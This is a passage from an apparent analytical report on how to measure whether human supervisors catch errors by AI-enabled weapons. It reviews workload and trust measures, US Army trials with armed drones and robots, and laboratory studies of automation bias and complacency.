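The four failures are not a reliable estimate of how often Wing's pilots miss bad weather. The weather report was a mock-up, because the researchers could not alter the pilots' usual weather tools, and the first two pilots were told less than the others about when to expect an update. Nearly all the pilots did better in the second session. But the weather change worked much like a seeded error, and it revealed a problem that neither the workload scores nor the average situation awareness score would have shown.

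### How many vehicles per operator?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula, called fan-out, for the number of vehicles that one person can handle:

vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If a drone can search by itself for 90 seconds before it needs 15 seconds of instructions, the operator has time for six other drones at 15 seconds each while it searches, so one operator can handle seven in total.

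The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. In practice drones wait, because the operator is busy, has not noticed them or needs time to work out what they were doing. A common correction adds waiting time to interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the number of drones one operator can handle falls from seven to 90 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1, or four.

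Fan-out is a poor measure of workload when a swarm's commander gives orders to groups. To handle 100 robots one at a time, at 15 seconds each, the OFFSET commander would have needed robots that could work alone for about 25 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Instead, the commander could send many robots to a task with one order, and drones with low batteries returned automatically. The number of decisions would have been a better measure of the commander's workload than the number of vehicles.

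A more serious flaw for weapon supervision is that the formula leaves out whether the operator notices errors. If the operator approves each drone's recommendation in one second without reading it, fan-out rises from 7 to 91. An unnoticed error can also make neglect time look longer, because nobody realises the drone has stopped working acceptably. Testers who chose a crew size by fan-out alone could reward the supervisors who checked least.

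Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that no single number applies. In two online studies, they had 34 people watch seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

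When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed. Workload ratings depended on the direction of the change and tended to stay higher after the swarm shrank, as if the earlier effort had not worn off. When the size changed by eight, people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease, but their workload ratings no longer depended on the direction. Hunt and colleagues describe these patterns from graphs and report no significance tests, so the details may not be reliable. A vanishing dot is also much simpler than a mislabelled target. Still, a tester who had only the ratings would have missed the change in accuracy.

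### What the other measures detect

Secondary tasks measure spare attention. The supervisor might have to press a button whenever a light comes on, and slow or missed responses suggest that the main job is using up their attention. But a sensible supervisor may ignore the light when busy, and a conscientious one may watch it too closely and neglect the weapon. An artificial light is also hard to justify when real drones are overhead. In the field, testers can instead time how quickly the supervisor responds to a task that is already part of the job, such as answering the radio.

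Heart measures are more practical. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more regular, and a chest strap can record both without interrupting anyone. But stress and physical effort also affect the heart, so fear can produce similar readings to a heavy workload. Adams and colleagues try to reduce this problem by combining several signals and checking whether they are rising or falling. The strap generally worked well at Fort Campbell, although the experimenter had to check its position and learn each commander's normal readings.

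Eye trackers can record where a person looks and the size of the pupil, which widens with mental effort but also in dim light. Gaze direction is especially useful for studying monitoring, because a supervisor who never looks at a symbol cannot read it, although looking at it doesn't guarantee noticing it. Only 3% of Wing pilots' recorded glances were at the weather report, which helps to explain the missed update, but the tracker could not show whether a pilot who glanced at the report had read the new wind speed. Trackers are better suited to a control room than to the field. Even in Wing's training facility, the device overheated twice and lost data when pilots moved their heads quickly.

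People under pressure may speak faster, louder or at a higher pitch. Speech is easy to record where crews already use radios, but supervisors who mostly watch may be silent for hours and produce no data in that time. Recordings can also be lost. At OFFSET, the team lost two days of speech recordings because of a missing component and an experimenter's mistake.

Utilisation is the share of time that a supervisor spends on tasks. Someone who handles requests for six minutes out of ten has a utilisation of 60%. It is the most practical of the measures to use in a field test, because most systems already log what their operators do. However, the logs don't record the work of watching. Wing's pilots used their displays and reference materials between 83 and 548 times per session, and Adams and colleagues had to count many of these actions from video. A pilot who recorded only 83 actions may have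 been watching carefully or not paying attention.

Situation-awareness probes test what the supervisor knows. In the best-known version, SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation and asks questions such as where the nearest aircraft is and what it will do next. This can reveal that a confident supervisor misunderstands the situation, but testers cannot freeze real drones in flight. They can instead ask short questions while the mission continues, as in the Wing study, but these may distract supervisors or hint at what they should be checking. The scoring can also be too generous. When no aircraft posed a threat, Wing's pilots could name any aircraft on the screen as the "most erratic" and be marked correct.

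### Feeling aware and being right

Supervisors can also rate their own awareness afterwards, which is the easiest method to use in the field. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, a laboratory study at Cranfield University in Britain. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and drone as up to three other vehicles approached. They had camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both.

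After each trial they filled in the NASA-TLX and a questionnaire called SART, which combines three groups of ratings:

awareness = understanding + attention available − attention demanded

Participants rated their awareness of hazards to the drone at 16.0 on average with cameras alone, and at 21.5 with the vest, with or without the cameras. The vest did not significantly change their workload ratings. Awareness was lower and workload higher for the drone than for the car, perhaps because hazards could also come from above and below.

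People felt more aware with a vest and blank screens than with working cameras. They may have been right, since the vest pointed to each hazard. Participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards they had noticed, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often these answers were correct. They cite an earlier comparison in which SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. Without the accuracy figures, readers cannot rule out that the vest mainly made people more confident.

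The experiment also left out the hardest part of monitoring, which is noticing an error without an alert, possibly after hours of waiting. In each trial, a tone announced the hazard after about ten quiet seconds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to slower tasks and longer sessions.

### Too little to do

Underload occurs when a job demands so little that the person's attention drifts. As with the helicopter pilots' ratings, a low workload score can mean either that someone is doing an easy job well or that they have stopped doing the job. Heart rate alone is unlikely to distinguish between the two.

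The cut-off for underload is also somewhat arbitrary. If the scores in the Wing study formed a bell curve with an average of 29 and a standard deviation of 7, about 10% would fall below the study's cut-off of 20. About 28% would fall below OFFSET's cut-off of 25, so the same pilots would count as underloaded almost three times as often, even though they were watching just as well.

One possible remedy is to give the supervisor more to do. Heard and colleagues built software that took over tasks when a person seemed overloaded and handed them back after three low workload estimates in a row. They report that the software improved overall performance in a pilot study with 18 people, but only eight participants used it, in three versions. It is also unclear whether extra work would help a weapon's supervisor, since it might keep the supervisor alert or draw attention away from the targets.

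Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to predict underload and overload. Sixty-four people supervised a simulated aircraft for 52.5 minutes, in seven blocks of light, normal or heavy work. Wearable sensors tracked their workload, and software used the last few minutes of estimates to forecast it one, two or four minutes ahead. That much warning could give a commander time to move work from one supervisor to another.

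With four minutes of data, the software's four-minute forecasts of overall workload had a correlation of 0.57 with the target values, compared with 0.14 for assuming that workload would stay the same. But the target values came from IMPRINT Pro, which had modelled the tasks before the experiment, so the software was learning to predict how much work the experimenters had scheduled. A good forecast therefore did not show that a supervisor was paying attention.

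The same experiment could have helped to show whether a low workload score is a warning sign or only reflects a quiet few minutes. In a light block, only one warning light or gauge needed the participant's attention in seven and a half minutes, compared with 15 a minute in a heavy block. Each participant had two or three light blocks, so the study should have produced at least 128 of these rare events. Giolando and Adams judged their forecasts against modelled workload, not missed events. Comparing the workload estimates just before each rare event with whether the participant responded would show what a low score means.

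## US Army trials of trust in AI-enabled weapons

A supervisor who has enough attention to check a weapon's recommendations may still not do so because they trust them. The US Army has therefore tried to measure how much soldiers trust weapons that use AI. Its Armaments Center in New Jersey did some of this work for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. There were then no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to the university's announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

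### Six events and 114 soldiers

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which Armaments Center researchers studied soldiers, most of them infantry. The main weapons were small drones that drop munitions and four-legged robots that carry a gun.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Table-top exercise** | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 |
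| **Drone demonstration** | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live drops |
| **Virtual environment** | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed robot |
| **Force-on-force exercises** | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 of them used the armed drone |
| **Engineering event** | 23 | Used the robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| **Live-fire event** | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained with the armed robot |

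The meaning of a trust rating depends on the event. At the table-top exercise, soldiers rated machines that they had only imagined using, so their answers reflect expectations. The 11 soldiers who used the drone in the mock battles filled in the questionnaire before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions, so their answers could show how trust changed as they got to know the weapon.

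The live-fire event ended early because all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators aligned its sights and finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably call the broken drones an important data point on trust, though a breakdown is much easier to notice than a wrong target.

The virtual environment came closer to testing whether soldiers notice less obvious errors. It included some of the errors that soldiers and machines had made at earlier events, and the researchers recorded how the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the weapons. The researchers do not report how many of the machines' errors the soldiers caught.

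### The questionnaire

Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for measuring trust in automation, robots and computers, according to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*. Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted a new one because the existing questionnaires are based mainly on answers from civilians or young service members with little field experience, few of whom had faced anything like a decision to kill.

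Experts at the West Point military academy, including a major and a sergeant first class, advised on the questionnaire. Soldiers say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) for tasks in which a mistake could be deadly. The tasks include staying hidden, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close direction. Some questions use a scale from 1 to 5, some are true-or-false, and others require a short written answer.

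Comparing the AI with a buddy makes an abstract question concrete, but the score then depends on the buddy. A soldier with an excellent partner might rate the AI lower than one whose partner is careless, even if both would use the AI the same way. A soldier who prefers the buddy may still accept every label on the screen when no buddy is there.

To check the questionnaire, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the questions measure trust, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust. They used answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering event, which 67 soldiers attended in total, and extracted four groups. Three made some sense, covering whether the machine works and follows the plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted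 of positive questions about trust, but they were negatively related to the factor underlying the group.

The minus sign may matter less than it seems, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. A bigger concern is that some questions about trust formed a separate group that the researchers could not interpret. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that a few questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Sixty-seven people is also a small sample for a factor analysis, and some of them answered several times, which adds less information than answers from different people.

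The questionnaire had therefore not yet been validated when Mezzacappa and colleagues published, and they report no trust scores from any event. They were still analysing the data, including a month of audio and video from soldiers' recorders and body cameras. Two of the events could test the questionnaire better than the factor analysis did. At the live-fire event, the drones performed better for some groups of soldiers than for others, so a valid questionnaire should show less trust among the groups whose drones performed worse. It should also show higher trust among soldiers who relied more on the weapons in the virtual environment.

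### What became of the centre

It is unclear whether CaTE still operates. It began as a pilot (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*) and then started what Carnegie Mellon University called a multiyear project. It published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons on 11 April 2025, according to the web note *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). That June, slides by Sablon (2025), the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, still listed the centre.

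There seems to be no public sign of its work in 2026, and no announcement that it has closed. Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that future funding would help ensure that their data were fully interpreted. If that funding did not come, the Army may have a large, only partly studied archive of data on soldiers working with armed robots.

### Gunnery with robotic combat vehicles

An earlier Army experiment did produce trust scores. In 2020, at Fort Carson in Colorado, four two-person crews fired the weapons of robotic combat vehicles by remote control from a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports each crew's scores in seven engagements. A crew needed at least 70 out of 100 to qualify in an engagement.

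| Crew | Qualifying scores (of 7) | Total points (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 7 | 689 |
| **6** | 7 | 685 |
| **4** | 6 | 600 |
| **7** | 3 | 299 |

(The paper gives Crew 3's total as 684, but the seven scores add up to 689.) The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Most of the failures came from Crew 7, the least experienced, who were slow to identify targets and to fire.

The same soldiers rated the vehicles poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the operators gave them an average of 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability, and the gunners gave them 3.5 and 2.0. The crews also rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The robotic vehicles' operators gave these an average of 26, while the other soldiers' averages ranged from 43 to 52. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard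 deviations above 30.

The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. In discussions afterwards, they expressed doubts about safety and reliability and said it could be hard to tell why a system had failed. Brewer and colleagues think the main reason may be that the technology was new and unfinished.

If so, the soldiers' low trust may have been well calibrated. The gunnery scores cannot show whether it was, because they measure the combined performance of the crew and the vehicle. A crew can score 100 by distrusting the automation and doing the work itself, or by leaving everything to automation that happens to work that day. Brewer and colleagues also report the trust ratings by role, not by crew, so readers cannot see whether the crews who trusted the vehicle least shot better or worse.

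Operators could have taken manual control for reasons other than low trust. For safety, the vehicle's speed was limited in autonomous mode, so an operator in a hurry would have switched that mode off however much they trusted it. The gunners rated the self-driving function poorly although they had never used it. They may have picked up this opinion from the operators beside them.

### Stated trust and reliance

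Stated trust is how much people say they trust a machine, while reliance is what they do with it, such as whether they accept its recommendations. Razin, who worked at IDA, and Alexander, who worked at DOT&E, also distinguish trust, which is a person's state of mind, from trustworthiness, which is how much the machine warrants that trust.

People sometimes rely on machines they don't trust. Razin and Alexander point out that an overloaded operator may accept a machine's advice because there is no time to do anything else. They also cite experiments in which people in simulated emergencies followed robots they did not trust into danger. The Fort Carson speed limit could have had the opposite effect and made soldiers avoid a function they trusted.

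Even when trust and reliance agree, neither may reveal who catches errors. Suppose that two operators of the airfield gun each see 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. (The figures are invented.)

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated trust (out of 100)** | 70 | 70 |
| **Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10)** | 0 | 8 |
| **Correct recommendations rejected (of 90)** | 0 | 3 |
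| **All recommendations accepted (of 100)** | 100 | 89 |
| **Average time spent checking each** | 1 second | 6 seconds |

Both operators can be reporting their trust honestly, since the gun is right 90% of the time and each has noticed that it is usually right. But A's catch rate is 0% and B's is 80%. The overall acceptance rate is only slightly more informative than the trust score. A third operator who rejected 11 recommendations at random would accept 89, as B does, but would stop only about one of the ten errors.

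### Measuring what operators do

If testers know which recommendations were wrong, they can use acceptance data to calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They need the same information to interpret a count of 20 overrides, because some or all of those overrides may have rejected correct recommendations.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. They had 28 people, 11 with military experience, direct four or eight simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. The software suggested routes, alternating between three minutes of good suggestions and three minutes of poor ones, some of which led through smoke or off the map. Participants had not been told that the quality would change. Every 30 seconds, they were prompted to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

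The participants opened 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. They were more likely to accept a set unread when they had just reported high trust, but the link was modest, and the statistical test probably overstates its certainty because it treats 749 decisions by 28 people as independent. Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission success.

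Participants who inspected the suggestions accepted good ones nearly three times as often as poor ones, but rejected poor ones only marginally more often than good ones. The published averages appear to be counts per block of time, not shares of the suggestions, so they do not show what proportion of poor suggestions participants caught. Some "good" suggestions were also out of date by the time participants read them, because the drone had flown on and would have had to turn back, so rejecting them might have been sensible. To score decisions, testers therefore have to know whether a recommendation was right when the operator decided, not only when the software made it.

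Participants also accepted more good suggestions in missions that began with good ones than in missions that began with poor ones. Testers who show each crew the machine's errors in the same order could mistake the effect of that order for a fixed habit of the crew.

How long an operator spends checking can help explain the two rates. If B's checks shrink from six seconds to one over a long shift, B may be starting to behave like A. But time is ambiguous, since an expert may need one second where a confused novice needs ten. In Hartzler's experiment, opening a suggestion counted as verifying it, whether or not the participant compared the route with the smoke on the map. The researchers think participants checked so often because they had few other tasks. The supervisor of a gun under attack would have less opportunity to check.

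Switching the system off is the clearest sign that an operator has stopped relying on it, so testers should record when it happens and what came just before. If an operator switches off the gun's software straight after a false label, distrust is a likely cause. If it happens at the start of every mission, the reason may be an order, or a function that is too slow to be worth using.

### What trust scores are good for

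Logs rarely record why an operator acted, which is the best argument for asking people about trust. An override looks the same in the data whether the operator distrusted the software or had just heard over the radio that a friendly helicopter was approaching. Logs of the Fort Carson gunners' actions would not have shown that they disliked a function they had never used. Trust scores can also give early warning of disuse. If soldiers rate a vehicle at 1.6 out of 7 after training, its developers should expect many of them to avoid its automation, and can ask why before the Army buys hundreds.

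Razin and Alexander go further and argue that failing to measure trust can have serious consequences. Their main example is Patriot, although the crews' trust was at most one of several causes of its friendly-fire incidents in 2003. They report that, before the war, the Army tested Patriot with a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Many of the friendly flights in the war had features absent from these tests. The crews' trust may have suited the system they had seen in tests and training, and nobody could have learned from a trust questionnaire that the war would be different.

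It would be a mistake to use trust scores in place of a catch rate. Citing earlier research, Razin and Alexander say that people may not begin to trust a system that performs below a threshold somewhere between 70% and 85%, depending on the task. A weapon that is right 99% of the time is well above that. Its supervisors will probably report high trust, and may have good reason to, but the score will not show what they do about the remaining 1%. (Laboratory experiments on complacency test this directly.)

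A trust score is also easy to raise without making the system more trustworthy. Razin and Alexander warn that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should want it to match the system's trustworthiness. They describe research in which the appearance of transparency alone reassured people. A contractor could raise the gun's trust score by adding plausible explanations to its display, without helping anyone to spot a mislabelled helicopter. In another IDA paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate argues that trust in AI is not a single thing and that designers cannot build it in.

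Razin and Alexander recommend combining validated questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures, to see whether people both say they trust a system and act as if they do. They want organisations to pay for the instruments this requires. Operator A would pass such a check easily, because A reports fairly high trust and accepts every recommendation. To detect that A accepts wrong recommendations, testers would also have to mark which ones were wrong. The Armaments Center may already be able to do this with its recordings from the virtual environment, where 26 soldiers used armed machines with errors that the researchers had inserted.

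## Laboratory experiments on catching a machine's rare failures

During the Second World War, British radar operators looking for submarines missed more contacts the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock whose pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps, which happened twelve times every half-hour. In the results he published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each later one.

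Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Later work showed that part of it can come from people becoming less willing to report doubtful signals, which lowers the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate.

Mackworth found that people did better if they worked in half-hour turns, or if someone told them after each jump whether they had caught it. A weapon's supervisor could work in short turns, but may never hear about an error they let through.

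The supervisor also differs from Mackworth's volunteers because a machine does most of the supervisor's work. Later experimenters tested whether people become worse at noticing a machine's errors when the machine is usually right.

### Steady and changing reliability

The best-known experiments are by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simple computer flight simulation, volunteers kept a marker on a target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and monitored an automatic routine that corrected faults on the engine gauges. When the routine failed to correct a fault, they had to notice and correct it themselves.

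Each volunteer did four 30-minute sessions, with 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. For some volunteers the routine always dealt with 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it always dealt with nine (56%). For the rest it switched between these two levels every ten minutes, so the average reliability was the same in the constant and variable conditions.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose routine kept changing in reliability. In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability changed.

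These failures were not very rare, since even the better routine failed about once every five minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) included only one failure in each 30-minute session, either early or late. Fewer people caught the late failure, and having other tasks made detection worse. Because each person either catches the one failure or misses it, measuring the share who catch it precisely requires many people.

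The armed forces had access to this research early. In 1992, the year of Hawley's warning about Patriot, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues wrote a report for the Navy, *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, which described a study of how changes in reliability affect the detection of failures.

### Missing an alarm and obeying a false one

In the gauge experiments, the machine failed by doing nothing. Psychologists call it an error of omission if the person then does nothing either, and an error of commission if the person follows wrong advice from the machine. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

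A supervisor who lets the airfield gun fire at a mislabelled helicopter makes something closer to an error of commission, because the signal is on the screen but is wrong. The experiments on complacency therefore don't measure how often supervisors would veto a mistaken engagement like this, though they do show how attention drifts.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in students using a similar flight simulation. When the automatic aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

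### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people shift their attention to their other tasks. The second gauge experiment supports this most directly, because the problem disappeared when people had no other tasks. On this account, a supervisor who also answers the radio and writes the log is more likely to miss a false label than one who only watches the screen. But only watching a screen for six hours brings the problem Mackworth found and the risk of having too little to do.

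People may also learn to expect success. The difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups suggests this, since both had the same three tasks and the same average reliability. A routine whose reliability keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of automation bias studies by Lyell and Coiera, which also found that people made more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

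A third possibility is that people who no longer do a task lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves afterwards. They had seen the information but understood less of what it meant. The gauge experiments provide little evidence about this explanation, because recognising a gauge fault takes no expertise. Lost knowledge probably matters more in judging a radar track, where the supervisor has to know how a returning helicopter normally behaves.

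Moray and Inagaki (2000) object to the word "complacency". Someone with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time, and it makes sense to check them rarely if they rarely need attention. That person will miss some failures even when dividing their attention well. Before calling them complacent, an experimenter would have to work out how often they should have looked. This is a fair criticism of the label, and it matters when assigning blame after an accident. It matters less to a tester, because a missed failure has the same consequences whether the supervisor was careless or reasonably occupied with other tasks.

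### Soldiers with imperfect identification aids

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) reports a 2002 experiment in which twelve American military police officers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed in camouflage and stayed up for three or four seconds unless hit. The officers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

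In some runs the rifle had a simulated identification aid. The soldier pressed a switch and heard either "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The perfect version identified all five friendly targets. The "60% reliable" version identified three and gave "unknown" for the other two. A real aid would do the same for a soldier whose transponder had failed, as the Tornado's did in 2003.

The soldiers knew which version they had. With the imperfect one, 12 of the 15 answers were "unknown". Two of the five friendly targets were among those 12, so a soldier who fired at every "unknown" would have shot at both.

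With the perfect aid, soldiers shot at few friendly targets however dark their goggles were. With the clearest goggles, the imperfect aid did about as well, though an experiment with only twelve people could have missed a difference. With darker goggles it did worse, probably because soldiers couldn't see the camouflage to correct the aid and had to rely on the answer in the headset. Using the aid did not significantly increase the number of missed enemies or cause a delay that would matter in practice.

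Kogler also describes an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was right only 60% of the time.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. In their simulation, 24 people used a rifle-mounted aid whose "unknown" answers were right 67% or 80% of the time. The half who were told these figures adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately than the half who had to work them out from experience.

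### West Point cadets and AI advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an online experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

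Cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In the easier rounds, when the advice was wrong, their estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the matched public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

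A trust questionnaire would not have detected this, because the two groups had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1).

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain some of it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but only to a limited extent when the groups differ this much.

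Cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because some will have made the same mistake before they saw its advice. The analysis did not count these cadets as biased when they kept their wrong answer. If cadets were right at first in 77% of these rounds, as in practice, and then switched to the wrong answer in 8% of all these rounds, they ended up right only about 69% of the time.

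The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, but most of these "rejections" were probably cadets who had already given the right answer and stuck to it. Although Kahn and colleagues describe counting only advice that contradicted a cadet's first answer, the count seems to include all the AI advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials. The paper has 516, but random advice would contradict the first answer in only half of the 524.

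Rejecting a machine's correct output can be deadly. According to the paper, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it.

Each cadet looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, which limits how far the study's results apply to weapons. The supervisor of the airfield gun sees the label first and may never form an independent opinion, so testers should not expect the same results from a crew that works this way. Asking for a human judgement first might be a good safeguard where there is time for it.

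Kahn and colleagues call their results "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". That overlooks Kogler's earlier experiment with twelve soldiers, although he counted friendly-fire shots and did not record whether the soldiers changed their minds.

### Experts and well-informed operators

Even experienced professional pilots have shown automation bias in some experiments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. All the pilots who received the warning and responded to it shut down the engine. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not existed. A tester who relied on interviews might have concluded that the pilots had checked the other instruments.

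Telling people when a machine is likely to fail has worked better. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the gauge task but told participants how the routine's reliability depended on circumstances. Participants caught its failures much more often than the earlier results would suggest, even when its reliability was high and constant. Kogler's soldiers also knew how reliable their imperfect aid was, and with clear goggles they seem to have used it well. In both experiments people could see the evidence for themselves, a gauge or a camouflage pattern, whereas a supervisor whose screen shows only a label cannot.

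### Remedies

Displaying a system's reliability is easy, but a single average does little to help a supervisor catch rare errors. If the airfield gun's screen shows that its labels are 99% correct, the supervisor learns that any given label is almost certainly right, which is a reason to stop checking. A figure that changes with the situation is more useful because it shows the supervisor when to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave instructor pilots a decision aid for ice on the aircraft, and those who could see the aid's confidence change made better use of it and stalled less often. However, this only works if the software's confidence drops when it is wrong. It may not have dropped when a Patriot computer classified a Tornado as a missile, because the aircraft's track met the computer's criteria.

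Knowing about a fault may not help people who lack the information to correct it. In a Canadian infantry simulation, a ten-second delay made the display of friendly positions far less useful, whether or not the players knew about the delay.

Training with failures lets people experience the machine being wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence than students who had only heard that the aid could be wrong. But they didn't check everything, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Training for a weapon would also have to include plausible errors, not only obvious ones like a frozen screen.

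Periodic manual control has more direct support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had volunteers do the gauge task for three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes, one group had to control the gauges by hand for ten minutes, while a second group had to do so only if they had been missing failures. Both groups then caught more of the automation's failures than people whose automation stayed on throughout, and the benefit persisted in the blocks that followed. The reason is unclear, but manual work might refresh people's knowledge of the gauges or simply remind them to look.

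The experiment covered only the next 40 minutes, and an engine gauge is easier to return to manual control than an air-defence battery. A crew could classify tracks by hand in a quiet hour with the launchers set to safe, but not during a mass attack. The 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 is also a warning about adding modes that people can forget.

### How far these people were from a gun crew

| | People | Time on the task | How often the machine was wrong |
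|---|---|---|---|
| **Parasuraman and colleagues, better constant routine** | Volunteers | Four half-hour sessions | 2 in 16 faults |
| **Kogler, imperfect aid** | 12 military police | Runs of 15 targets | 2 in 15 answers |
| **Kahn and colleagues** | 236 cadets | About 12 minutes | About half the advice |
| **Patriot in Iraq** | Trained crews | Long shifts over several weeks | Unknown |

The stakes were also low. The cadets earned 0.1% of their course marks for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. The soldiers in Kogler's study fired live ammunition, but at silhouettes.

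These differences could raise or lower the share of errors a supervisor catches. A real crew has more training and a much stronger reason to care, but it also has longer shifts, less sleep and fewer errors to keep it alert. Airport studies have found that people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Fear could sharpen attention or narrow it to the nearest threat. The laboratory results are good evidence that a supervisor's catch rate can fall sharply when the machine is reliable and the supervisor has other work to do. They don't establish the rate for a particular gun, so a safety case should not use the 33% from a gauge task.

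### The first failure in a test

Suppose testers seed ten false labels into one crew's exercise to measure how well crews catch them. The crew misses the first and "shoots down" a friendly helicopter. An umpire stops the exercise, and from then on the crew checks every label and catches the other nine. The measured catch rate is 90%, but in a war the first error would have killed the helicopter's crew.

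The first error a crew meets is therefore the most informative, since only that error tests the trust the crew developed in training and on uneventful shifts. Once the crew knows about an error, its performance on later errors shows how well it does when suspicious. This is also useful to know, because a battery that has just had a near miss is in the same state. Testers should report results for the first error and for later errors separately, not average them.

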